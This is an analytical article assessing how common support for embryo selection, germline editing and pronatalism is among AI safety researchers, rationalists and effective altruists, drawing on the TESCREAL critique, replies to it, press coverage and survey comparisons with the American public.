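# How representative embryo-selection and pronatalist advocacy is of the AI safety community

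## What critics claim, and about whom

Critics of AI safety, the field that works to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, say it has close ties to projects for breeding or engineering more intelligent children and for raising birth rates. Judging this claim requires knowing how many people in the field approve of such projects, how many work on them or fund them, and whether either number is unusual.

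### Embryo selection, germline editing and pronatalism

In embryo selection, a clinic tests a few cells from each embryo created through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and the parents choose which embryo to implant. According to Mother Jones (2026), patients in 44 percent of IVF cycles already screen for extra chromosomes and for single-gene disorders such as Tay-Sachs disease. Critics object more to a newer service that ranks embryos by polygenic scores, which add up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants to predict traits such as height, cancer risk or IQ. Parents may buy the same test to avoid a disease or to have a cleverer child, but only selection to improve a trait counts as enhancement here.

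The expected gain in IQ is small. Mother Jones cites a 2019 paper in *Cell* that found an average gain of 2.5 IQ points from choosing among five embryos, on a scale where a typical score is around 100. One reason is that a couple's embryos differ far less than the tens of thousands of people whose genomes researchers use to build the genetic scores for ranking embryos. Kaitlyn Gallacher of Nucleus, a company that sells these rankings, told the magazine that the science has "advanced significantly" since then, particularly for IQ. Sophie von Stumm, who studies cognitive development at the University of York, still called the improvement "a very minimal gain".

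Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell, so that later generations inherit the change. Existing gene therapies alter only some of a living patient's cells, such as those in the liver. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV, and China sentenced him to three years in prison. Developed countries ban germline editing or restrict it tightly. Editing for intelligence would be much harder than correcting a single faulty gene, because it would mean altering dozens to thousands of sites at once.

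Pronatalism is the view that birth rates are too low and that people should have more children. It need not involve genetics, since a government may pay parents a child allowance without any interest in their genes, and a couple who screen embryos for cystic fibrosis may have no opinion about the national birth rate. Some advocates, however, link birth rates to genetics. Jonathan Anomaly, now communications director of the embryo-selection company Herasight, wrote in a 2018 paper, "Defending Eugenics", that low fertility among successful, well-educated women would harm the gene pool.

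### Four groups that critics run together

People who work on AI safety do research, policy work, campaigning or grant-making aimed at preventing severe harm from AI. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people do this work full-time, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical jobs. The estimate is rough, and the field has probably grown since. A dozen people would be about one percent of a field of that size.

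Effective altruists try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Their movement has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, though many members work on global poverty or animal welfare rather than AI.

Rationalists belong to a network that formed around LessWrong, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better. Many worry about AI, but most work in other fields.

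Another group is the executives and investors who build AI, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Several have also invested in embryo companies. Their views on AI risk vary widely, and Andreessen wants faster development, which puts him at odds with most of the AI safety field.

These groups overlap. Yudkowsky is a rationalist who also works on AI safety, and Anthropic employs safety researchers while building some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. Still, a fact about one group is evidence about another only to the extent that they share members or money. An AI executive's investment in embryo selection, or a rationalist's blog post about it, is poor evidence of what a safety researcher thinks of it.

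### The TESCREAL paper

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make the critics' case most fully in their paper "The TESCREAL bundle", published in April 2024 in an issue of the journal First Monday on the theme *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Torres is a philosopher who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it.

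The acronym TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies. Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves, and extropianism was its first organised form. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to bring about a sudden break in history. Cosmists want humanity's descendants to spread through the universe and re-engineer it. The last three are rationalism, effective altruism, and longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.

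Critics make a historical claim and a claim about the present. The historical claim is that the framework behind much of the drive for AGI "is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", in the words of the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society republished. Jaiswal (2025), summarising the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve the population over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and biotechnology seemed to make improvement possible within a single generation.

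The biologist Julian Huxley connects the waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* gives the following account of the rest of the lineage. Transhumanists founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest in AI safety. LessWrong followed in 2009. Effective altruism, which shares many members with the rationalists, became an organised movement in 2011, and longtermism grew out of it.

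This chain of people and institutions is real and runs through places that matter to AI safety, but it is weak evidence about what anyone believes today. Galton also gave statistics the ideas of correlation and regression, and nobody suspects statisticians of eugenics for using them. The history counts against living people only if they inherited the old attitudes along with the ideas.

Gebru and Torres say that they did. According to the abstract, racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". In a passage that Jaiswal quotes they go further and call such attitudes "pervasive within the TESCREAL community". A digest of the paper by Globaia sets out the main evidence:

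- In 1996, leading figures on the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence.
- Prominent rationalists cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, with approval.
- Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might outbreed more intelligent ones.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people called PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that it deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100. People working on AI scored highest, and people working on poverty or climate change scored low.

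Each item concerns an identifiable person or organisation, and together they show that some influential people in these circles have held such views or placed great importance on IQ. But "widespread" and "pervasive" are claims about what share of people hold these views, which the method could not measure. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres read texts by leading figures, drew on investigative reporting about projects and money, and used histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They did not survey anyone. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the two in 2023, Torres recalled that once you start looking for discriminatory attitudes in the community, "they sort of pop up everywhere". Such a search can find examples, but it can't show how many people have never expressed those attitudes.

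Little of the evidence concerns embryo selection or birth rates, either. PELTIV was a way of ranking people by their expected usefulness to a movement, and the mailing-list messages are about race. Only the passage on dysgenic pressures deals with who has children, and it describes a possible danger without proposing a breeding programme. A critic can fairly answer that someone who prizes intelligence and thinks it largely inherited has a motive to favour selecting for it. That inference is reasonable enough to check by asking people their views or looking at what they fund.

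### Builders, safety researchers or both

As worded, the paper mainly criticises the movement to build AGI. Gebru and Torres present safety mostly as cover for the companies involved, arguing that talk of existential risk lets them call themselves "AI safety" organisations while they build unsafe products and gather power.

Torres had criticized a wider group a year earlier, in the 2023 Truthdig essay *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The essay places "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want AGI sooner, inside the same worldview. Torres argues that both groups envision a technological utopia but disagree about the odds of reaching it. Torres credits longtermists with pioneering AI safety as a field, and says the "stench of eugenics" is all over the whole community. The criticism therefore covers both builders, who are the paper's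 main target, and safety researchers, whom the essay explicitly includes.

It is harder to tell who belongs to the bundle, because the essay gives two definitions of a "TESCREAList". The first is someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and the second is anyone "linked to more than one" of them. Under the second, looser definition, an effective altruist who researches AI safety for longtermist reasons qualifies, even if they have never thought about embryo selection.

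Gebru has used the label even more loosely. People of Color in Tech (2023) reported a May 2023 tweet in which Gebru said that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. Gebru's grounds were that Bengio had written about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom, neither of which has anything to do with heredity. In the conversation with Torres, Gebru said that Bengio "was not in that bundle" before and described Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, in similar terms. Both came to their concern about AI from mainstream machine-learning research. Even by Gebru's account, then, some of the best-known people warning about AI do not come from the lineage that the paper traces.

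Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who wants to build AGI subscribes to these worldviews, and that people in AI may not realise how close they are to them. Torres writes in the Truthdig essay that not every TESCREAList holds the community's most radical views, but adds that its most influential figures often champion them. Globaia gives a similar caveat more prominence, placing it before its account of the seven ideologies. If membership of the bundle does not settle what a person thinks about enhancement, claims about each group and organisation need their own evidence. Critics can still argue that leaders set the tone, but that argument also depends on what those leaders have said and funded.

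### Replies to the paper

The fullest reply is Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan accepts part of the critics' case, agreeing that a name for shared assumptions is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that descendants of humanity should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything but would seem to a medieval peasant to share a belief in liberal democracy.

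Brennan objects that Torres treats the shared premises of a conversation as beliefs that every participant holds, so that anyone who accepts one idea must accept the rest. Brennan points out that it is not uncommon for an effective altruist to find the arguments about AI risk convincing but reject transhumanism, and adds in a footnote that many people working on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. This is a good objection to inferring people's views from their membership in a group. But Brennan does not directly answer the charge of eugenics, because most of the essay is about thought experiments, nuclear risk and technological progress, and it does not go through the evidence about IQ and race.

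David Wood similarly argues in *Against Contractionism*, published in Mindplex, that every component of the bundle contains a "rich variety" of positions. He also reports that, in his experience, people who build technology do not base their daily decisions on abstract arguments about the far future. This is one person's impression, and Gebru and Torres could offer their own.

Part of the dispute is about the word "eugenics". Torres calls transhumanism a form of "liberal eugenics", a term philosophers use too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts liberal eugenics, which leaves the decision to individuals, with authoritarian eugenics, in which states coerced people in the name of social goods and relied on bad science about heredity. Torres replies that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice, a prediction that needs its own argument. Someone who hears that a researcher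 "supports eugenics" may picture forced sterilisation when the researcher only thinks parents should be free to choose among their embryos.

By contrast, *most people endorse some form of eugenics*, an essay on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruists, embraces the word "eugenics". It was written partly in answer to accusations against Bostrom and the movement. It opens with a German couple whom the state forbade to marry and whose relationship put the man in prison, and it argues from practices that most societies already accept, such as bans on incest. If that is right, approving of something that fits the word hardly distinguishes effective altruists from other people. But the argument relies on a very broad use of the word, and supporting laws against incest does not imply any view on choosing embryos for IQ. The essay also does not show how common approval is within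 the movement, which is what critics want to know.

### Two press accounts

Most readers know the claim from journalism. On 12 August 2025 the Wall Street Journal published Zusha Elinson's "Inside Silicon Valley's Growing Obsession With Having Smarter Babies". The opening, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, introduces the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He spent seven years on AI safety research, concluded that nobody would solve the problem soon, and now promotes technology for making smarter humans who might solve it. Elinson also quotes Jennifer Donnelly, a matchmaker who charges technology executives up to $500,000, and describes parents who pay up to $50,000 for genetic testing. According to Howard Gardner's *The “Smarter” Babies of Silicon Valley*, the Journal also interviewed the pronatalist couple Simone and Malcolm Collins.

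The passage most relevant to AI safety is about the rationalists, whom Elinson describes as a group of computer scientists in Berkeley who fear that AI threatens humanity's existence. In the excerpt in Law in Action's *Silicon Valley Has Best Genes for Embryos*, Steve Hsu, co-founder of the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, says that "some of these guys" are committed to a long-term eugenics programme in which smarter humans would make AI safe.

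Hsu may well be right, but he said only "some" and gave no number, so his claim could be true of three people or three hundred. He also helped to found a company in the embryo-selection business, so the people who discuss embryos with him are unlikely to be typical rationalists. Elinson calls this "the most unusual motive" for wanting smarter babies. The story is mostly about parents who want their own children to succeed. Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist at Harvard Medical School, attributes that attitude to the parents' belief that they owe their own success to "good genes".

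Not all retellings of the Journal article keep its qualifiers. Illinois Lawyer Now (2025) faithfully refers to "some rationalist thinkers". But the commentary on Howard Gardner's site says that followers of the craze "often" cite loftier hopes and maintain that their chosen embryos will one day save the world from AI and climate change. This makes a motive that the Journal called the most unusual seem common among customers.

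Mother Jones returned to the subject in its May/June 2026 issue, in an article that also began with Benson-Tilsen. About ten people spoke or wrote to the magazine. They include Gallacher; Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus; Anomaly of Herasight; Malcolm Collins; and Chase Denecke, a co-founder of the germline-editing company Bootstrap Bio. Most of the others are academics who doubt the science or object to the ethics, including von Stumm and the gene-editing scientist Fyodor Urnov. Benson-Tilsen is the only one the article presents as having worked on AI safety, and he had left the institute where he did that work.

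The magazine generalises about AI's financiers, a different group from the Journal's. It writes that the idea of creating superbabies to stop a dangerous AI is "capturing the fancy—and the wallets" of the billionaires who paid for the AI boom, and it names technology investors who have backed embryo companies. It hardly mentions safety researchers other than Benson-Tilsen.

The article's reporting supports the claim only in part. It shows that people with large stakes in AI have invested in genetics companies, but not that they did so to control AI. Sadeghi traces his company to the death of a 15-year-old cousin from a suspected heart disorder. The editing companies Preventive and Manhattan Genomics say they want to prevent disease, though Urnov and the political scientist Jennifer Denbow do not believe the work will stop there. Bootstrap Bio is the company in the article whose founders argued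 most openly that humanity needs smarter people to survive AI, and Denecke told the magazine that it had closed for lack of funding. It would have been an obvious investment for billionaires persuaded by that argument.

Both accounts are legitimate journalism about a real phenomenon, but the reporters found their subjects by looking for people involved in making smarter babies. That method will find AI safety researchers who promote enhancement but miss those who have never thought about it. Both stories also open with the same man, which makes it easy to count him twice. To learn how common such people are, one has to start from the AI safety field and count how many of its members are involved in the enhancement business.

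### Approval, commitment and over-representation

Three measures make the claim testable.

Approval is the share of a group that thinks a practice acceptable or good, so a famous member's opinion counts the same as any other member's. Surveys measure approval, and the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. A person may approve of screening embryos for Tay-Sachs disease but disapprove of ranking them by IQ, or may think parents should be free to do both without wanting to do either.

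Commitment is the share of a group's people, money or official positions devoted to promoting a practice. Researchers can measure it from job histories, grant records and published policies. Because commitment requires time or money and approval doesn't, commitment will nearly always be the smaller figure. The gap can be large. Many people, for example, approve of organ donation but have never worked for a transplant charity.

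Over-representation is how much more common a view is in a group than among the public or among otherwise similar people. It can be measured for approval or for commitment, and the results may differ sharply. Suppose a field has 1,000 people, of whom 600 approve of selecting embryos for intelligence and five work to promote it. If half of the public also approves, approval is only 1.2 times as common in the field as among the public. If one person in 100,000 among the public works to promote the practice, commitment is 500 times as common in the field, even though 995 of its members do no such work. A critic's claim that the field produces far more than its share of enhancement advocates and a defender's claim that hardly anyone in it is one could therefore both be true.

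The choice of comparison group can also change the answer. AI safety researchers tend to be young, highly educated and comfortable with new technology, and people like that may view genetic selection more favorably whatever they think about AI. A gap between the field and the general public might therefore shrink or disappear if the field were compared with software engineers or biology students of the same age. A gap that remained would be better evidence that something about AI safety, or about the networks it recruits from, attracts people to enhancement.

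## What surveys of rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers show

No known survey asks AI safety researchers about embryo selection, germline editing or birth rates. The closest evidence concerns rationalists, and the most direct part of it comes from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which asked readers whether they would genetically modify their own children and what they thought of other people doing so. Pollsters have asked the American public similar questions, which allows a rough comparison, but nobody seems to have asked both groups identically worded questions.

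### The 2016 LessWrong survey

Volunteers have run a census of LessWrong readers in most years since 2009. By 2016 many rationalists spent their time on other sites, so the organisers tried to reach them there too and called that year's census a "diaspora" survey. 3,083 people took part, the most in any year, and more of them followed Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, than LessWrong. The organisers also added a set of questions on genetic engineering.

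Nearly everyone who answered, 95.9 percent, would consider having a child genetically modified for some reason. That includes people who would do it only to spare a child a fatal illness, so it reveals little about enhancement. Other questions separated the possible purposes:

| Purpose | Would do it for their own child | View others doing it positively or mostly positively | View others doing it negatively or mostly negatively |
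|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing disease | 85.5% | 90.7% | 2.5% |
| Improvement | 67.8% | 74.3% | 9.1% |
| Cosmetic changes, such as height or eye colour | 31.0% | 35.4% | 29.5% |

The figures for respondents' own children count only unqualified "yes" answers. Asked about improvement, another 27 percent answered "maybe a little" or said it would depend on how strong the improvement was, and 5 percent said no. Opinions of other people's choices were nearly as favourable, and 149 of the 1,641 people who answered objected. But the same respondents split almost evenly over cosmetic changes.

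These numbers have several weaknesses. One is that a software bug removed every "yes" answer to the question about improving one's own child, so the analyst recovered the count from the database by hand. The recovered count looks sound, because the other three answers add up to 32.3 percent, which leaves 67.7 percent for "yes".

The wording is a bigger problem, because the organisers gave two examples of improvement, raising a child's intelligence and lowering the risk of schizophrenia, and schizophrenia is a disease. In a 2023 survey of American adults by researchers at Harvard Medical School, 72 percent approved of selecting embryos by their risk of psychiatric conditions, but only 36 percent approved of selecting them by behavioural traits. The LessWrong question about other people's children had no examples of its own but used the same phrase, "improvement purposes", so some respondents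 probably still had schizophrenia in mind. The 74.3 percent therefore likely overstates approval of selecting or editing for intelligence alone, but nobody can now work out by how much.

Small changes in wording also affected these respondents' answers. Sixty-six people said they would never consider modifying a child for any reason, but only 28 refused when another question mentioned preventing an inheritable disease.

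Only 53 percent of those who took the survey gave an opinion on genetic improvement. If everyone who skipped the question disapproved, approval would fall to 40 percent. That is an extreme assumption, and people's reasons for skipping probably had little to do with genetics. Questions on effective altruism and interest in politics drew only about 1,700 answers each, which suggests that many people tired of the long questionnaire and stopped. Self-selection is harder to correct for. The survey was open to anyone who chose to take it, and people who volunteer for a rationalist census may be keener on rationalist ideas than those who only read the blogs.

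Even a flawless survey of this group would reveal little about AI safety workers, because few of the respondents can have worked in AI safety. Only 17.2 percent chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100, fewer than chose engineered pandemics (22.5 percent) or nuclear war (20.6 percent). Respondents also reported giving less to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute over the previous year (about $142,000) than to the Against Malaria Foundation ($484,000). Thirty-nine percent called themselves effective altruists, and 18 percent took part in that community.

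The published results do not break down opinions on genetics by opinions on AI. Such a breakdown would be useful because 271 people named AI as the most likely catastrophe, and the analyst said that answers could be compared row by row. However, it would only show opinions in 2016. Since then, the AI safety field has grown much larger, and LessWrong has published much more writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

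### How the American public compares

Three surveys covered the general public. *The Public and Genetic Editing, Testing, and Therapy* (2016), by STAT and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports a telephone survey of 1,000 American adults in January of that year, a few months before the LessWrong survey. Interviewers asked 520 of them the questions on editing. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 6,823 American adults in January 2022 and asked each person about only one service: embryo selection by polygenic scores, gene editing or a preparation course for the SAT, the American college admissions test. The Harvard Medical School researchers surveyed more than 1,400 people between March and July 2023.

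| Who answered | What they were asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong Diaspora respondents, 2016 | Whether they view others genetically modifying their children for improvement positively or mostly positively | 74% |
| US adults, 2016, STAT and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health | Whether editing unborn babies for intelligence or physical characteristics should be legal | 11% |
| US adults, 2022, Meyer and colleagues | Whether they would probably use embryo selection to raise a child's odds of attending a top college | 38% |
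| US adults, 2022, Meyer and colleagues | Whether they would probably use gene editing for the same purpose | 28% |
| US adults, 2023, Harvard Medical School | Whether they approve of selecting embryos by behavioural traits | 36% |
| US adults, 2023, Harvard Medical School | Whether they approve of selecting embryos by physical traits | 30% |

The American interviewers asked whether editing should be legal, not whether people had a good opinion of it, so the almost sevenfold difference between the first two rows is not a reliable measure of how much more likely rationalists are than other people to approve of enhancement. Someone may dislike a practice without wanting to ban it, or approve of it in principle but want it banned until it is safe.

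The interviewers also read out arguments on both sides before asking. The arguments against included irreversible harm and a society of genetic "haves" and "have nots". Hearing such arguments first can change the result a great deal. In a smaller study of about 200 people, the Harvard Medical School team listed possible concerns at either the start or the end of the questionnaire, and overall approval of embryo screening was 28 percentage points lower among those who saw the list first. Nobody knows whether the effect would have been as large in 2016, when the interviewers also gave arguments in favour. But even if all 28 points were added to the 11 percent, the public would still be far below the rationalists.

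In early 2016, 26 percent of the American public would have legalised editing unborn babies to reduce their risk of serious disease, and 65 percent would have banned it. Among the LessWrong respondents, 91 percent viewed modification to prevent disease favourably. The gap on disease is therefore about 65 points, close to the 63-point gap on improvement. Rationalists differed from the public in 2016 largely in being comfortable with altering a child's genes at all. If they had been especially enthusiastic about cleverer children, the gap on improvement should have been clearly wider than the gap on disease.

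Familiarity may explain some of this, since readers of rationalist blogs had surely heard about editing unborn babies. In the STAT and Harvard poll, 69 percent of people had heard little or nothing about it. Among those who had heard or read about it, 41 percent would have legalised it to prevent disease, twice the share among the rest.

Meyer and colleagues asked whether people would use the technology themselves. They told respondents to assume that they were going through IVF, that the service was free and safe, and that it would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 percent, a modest and realistic benefit. The 38 and 28 percent are the shares who put their own likelihood of using the service above one half. These assumptions remove most of the practical reasons for saying no, so the figures cannot predict how many parents would pay for the service at a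 clinic. They do show that a large minority of ordinary Americans have no fixed objection to choosing embryos for something close to intelligence. In the same survey, 58 percent had no moral objection to polygenic embryo selection for "medical and nonmedical traits", and 41 percent had none to gene editing for the same purposes.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds much AI safety work, paid for part of this study. But the article hardly reads as advocacy. It warns that selection could deepen inequality, and its main experiment was preregistered.

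Attitudes to reproductive technology can also change quickly, so answers from 2016 and 2022 should be compared with caution. Meyer and colleagues note that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll, but more than 60 percent supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born. The gap between rationalists and everyone else may have narrowed since 2016 because everyone else's views have changed, but there is no way to tell without a newer survey of rationalists.

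### Comparing rationalists with people like them

The average American is a poor match for LessWrong readers, whose mean age in 2016 was 28. But age and education made only a limited difference in the study by Meyer and colleagues. People under 35 put their likelihood of using embryo selection at 48 percent on average, compared with 43 percent in the whole sample. For gene editing, the figures were 41 and 34 percent. People with a bachelor's degree were eight points more willing than those without one to use embryo selection, and six points more willing to use gene editing. These differences would close only a small part of the gap between 74 percent and the public's figures, so rationalists in 2016 probably approved of enhancement more than other young graduates did.

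In November 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, published a poll of 1,100 people that it had commissioned from YouGov. In *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies*, Brown (2025) reported that four in five had at least some concerns about how people could use embryo screening. Brown favours banning or restricting tests for intelligence and appearance. Having concerns need not mean opposing screening, since 72 percent of people in the Harvard Medical School survey approved of it even though 92 percent were at least slightly concerned that it would create false expectations about the child.

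According to The Federalist's *4 in 5 Americans Are Concerned About Silicon Valley's Unregulated Embryo Screening* (2025), most people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 wanted to outlaw screening embryos for predicted intelligence, personality or physical traits. Even for medical traits, only 21 percent of them were glad that such screening existed and would use it themselves, compared with 45 percent of Kamala Harris's voters. The Federalist is a conservative magazine that opposes the practice, but the figures come from a YouGov sample.

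Effective altruists lean strongly to the left. In the 2024 EA Survey, 70 percent of respondents placed themselves on the left and 4.5 percent on the right, while 7.3 percent called themselves libertarian. Libertarians were more common in the LessWrong census of the same year, at 28 percent, alongside 36 percent liberals, 18 percent social democrats and 5 percent conservatives. Three of the 258 people who answered chose "reactionary", and one chose "social Darwinist".

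If Democrats are more willing than Republicans to use embryo screening, a group with almost no conservatives will seem more supportive of screening than the general public, regardless of its views on AI. A fair test of over-representation would compare effective altruists with left-leaning graduates of the same age. Nobody appears to have done this.

### Whether they have children

The LessWrong censuses since 2022 contain better data on family size than on genetics. Their organiser, who writes under the name Screwtape, asked how many children respondents had and whether they planned to have more. People without children were told to answer "yes" if they wanted some.

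| Census | Respondents | Median age | Have no children | Want children, or more of them | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 186 | 28 | 82.5% | 32.6% | 26.5% |
| 2023 | 558 | 29 | 85% | 34.5% | 26.5% |
| 2024 | 279 | 31 | 83.2% | 33.5% | 27.2% |

Big families are rare. In 2024 only eight people out of 273 had three or more children.

Youth explains part of this, since half the respondents in 2023 were under 30, but it cannot explain all of it. That year, 269 respondents were 30 or over, and 77 respondents of any age had children. Even if all 77 parents were 30 or over, only about 29 percent of that age group had children. In the general population, most people over 30 have children.

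In 2021, EA Forum users discussed this under the title *Why do so few EAs and Rationalists have children?* One commenter suspected that similar people in expensive places such as the San Francisco Bay Area were also avoiding children, because housing is usually the largest direct cost of having them, but thought some difference would remain after allowing for this. Sex also complicates the census figures, because about nine in ten respondents were male at birth and men tend to become parents later than women.

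Most LessWrong respondents were born in the 1990s or 2000s, so comparing them with older generations would exaggerate the difference. *Young Adults Want Fewer Children*, a post on the blog Probably Overthinking It about the US government's National Survey of Family Growth, reports that people born in those decades have fewer children than earlier generations had at the same ages and are less likely to intend to have any.

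Rationalists are not unusually likely to want children themselves, either. In the 2025 American Family Survey, as Beliefnet reported, 45 percent of childless adults under 50 wanted children, including 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 91 people wanted children or more children, and 227 had none. Even if all 91 were childless, they would be only 40 percent of the childless respondents. The American survey allowed "probably" as an answer, while the census offered only "yes", "no" and "uncertain", so some LessWrong respondents who would have said "probably" must have chosen "uncertain". Rationalists therefore probably want children about as often as other Americans, or somewhat less often.

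Slate Star Codex readers who have children seem glad they did. *Bundles Of Joy* (2018) reports a survey in which Alexander asked them to rate their happiness with the decision from 1 to 5. The mean was 4.43 and the median 5, among 1,768 men and 177 women. Parents were also more satisfied with life, but they were better off financially and romantically too, so children may not be the reason. The post is about whether parents are glad they had children and has no bearing on whether a country's birth rate is too low. A critic could still call it gentle encouragement from one of the most widely read rationalists, and Alexander opened it with a warning that it might create mild social pressure to have children.

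None of these surveys included a question on whether falling birth rates are a serious problem or whether governments should try to raise them. The number of children people have or want doesn't settle their views on this, since someone can want four children without having any view on demography, and a childless student may think low fertility is the most important problem of our time. The figures are evidence against the idea that rationalists tend to have large families, but they don't show how many rationalists are pronatalists.

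### What later surveys asked instead

Later surveys did not regularly repeat the genetics questions from 2016. The 2023 LessWrong census included a statement about genetically modified organisms in farming, which respondents strongly endorsed, but nothing about modifying people. In 2024 Screwtape asked how much respondents would pay for an extra five points of IQ, and the median among 186 people was $20,000. The question was part of a loop of four that tested whether people put consistent values on IQ, money, LessWrong and AI chatbots. It was not meant to measure enthusiasm for enhancement, though one respondent guessed afterwards that the census was doing research for adult intelligence enhancement. It also asked about the respondent's own IQ, not about embryos.

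*2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025) proposed reusing the 2024 questions with some changes and dropping most of those on politics and IQ. The census opened in December 2025. By mid-2026, LessWrong's index of survey posts, *Surveys*, had listed no results from it.

Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, runs the largest surveys of this circle. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) had 5,975 respondents. Alexander picked out as most interesting the answers on Trump, long COVID, architecture, shoplifting, cryptocurrency and ayahuasca, but none on enhancement or birth rates. The blog's readers are also less closely connected to AI safety than LessWrong's. Only 12.7 percent identified fully as rationalists and 11.9 percent as effective altruists, although many more said "sorta" to each.

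Judging by their titles, the surveys of AI safety researchers in LessWrong's index cover subjects such as which alignment resources are useful, what tools researchers use, how an AI catastrophe might happen and what AI governance should aim for. No title suggests questions about heredity or family. Critics who call enhancement popular among AI safety researchers and defenders who call it marginal are therefore both arguing without a direct measurement.

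A survey could easily estimate support for embryo selection or pronatalism among alignment researchers. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 62 people counted themselves as full members of the AI alignment community, and another 75 said "sorta". Asking the 62 a single question on either topic would have given an estimate accurate to within about 12 percentage points if they were a random sample of alignment researchers. They were not, because researchers who never visit LessWrong had little chance of taking part.

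### A worked example

No one has asked the researchers themselves, so the best available method is to estimate their views from those of the groups they come from. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to show how the estimate depends on the mix of people in the field.

Suppose that 74 percent of the rationalists in AI safety approve of enhancement, the share in the 2016 survey. Suppose also that 35 percent of everyone else in the field approves, which is close to the recent American figures for selecting embryos by traits unrelated to disease. If *r* is the rationalists' share of the field, then

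approval in the field = 0.74 × *r* + 0.35 × (1 − *r*).

If rationalists make up 10 percent of the field, they contribute 7.4 percentage points and the others 31.5, for a total of 39 percent. The table also covers the case where the others are as opposed as the public was to editing for intelligence in January 2016, when only 11 percent thought it should be legal.

| Rationalists' share of the field | Approval if 35% of others approve | Approval if 11% of others approve |
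|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 17% |
| 30% | 47% | 30% |
| 60% | 58% | 49% |

Under the more favourable assumption about non-rationalists in the field, the field's approval rate is 1.1 to 1.7 times the public's. Under the less favourable one, total approval is lower but is a larger multiple of the public rate, up to 4.4 times. The estimate is therefore quite sensitive to the views of non-rationalists, whom the LessWrong surveys leave out.

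The rationalists' true share of the field is also unknown. In the census, 24 percent of the 2024 respondents called themselves full members of the AI alignment community, but that is the share of rationalists who belong to AI alignment. The formula requires the share of AI safety workers who are rationalists, which can be very different.

The example also assumes that rationalists who work on AI safety view enhancement as other rationalists do. They could be more favourable, since some see smarter humans as a way to solve the alignment problem. They could also consider it less important. The median respondent in 2024 expected the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction, by 2040, when a child conceived today would be in early adolescence and too young to have helped with research. Someone who believes this may find embryo selection acceptable but see no point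 in working on it.

### From approval to advocacy

These figures don't measure commitment. A respondent who ticks "mostly positive" has spent a few seconds giving an opinion, usually on a subject someone else raised, and may never think about enhancement again.

The 2016 survey shows that many more people in this group can approve of an idea than act on it. One question was about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Ninety-two percent of those who answered thought that it worked in principle or might work, but only 2.9 percent had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. Only 106 people believed that cryonics as companies then practised it would work, and 14 of them had signed up. Similarly, 79 percent of respondents viewed effective altruism favourably, but only 18 percent took part in its community.

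Even signing up for cryonics is a private decision, whereas promoting enhancement means trying to change what other people do. The proportions for cryonics can't be applied directly to enhancement, because cryonics is expensive and available now, while germline editing is largely off limits. But they are a reason not to assume that a rationalist who approves of enhancement is campaigning for it.

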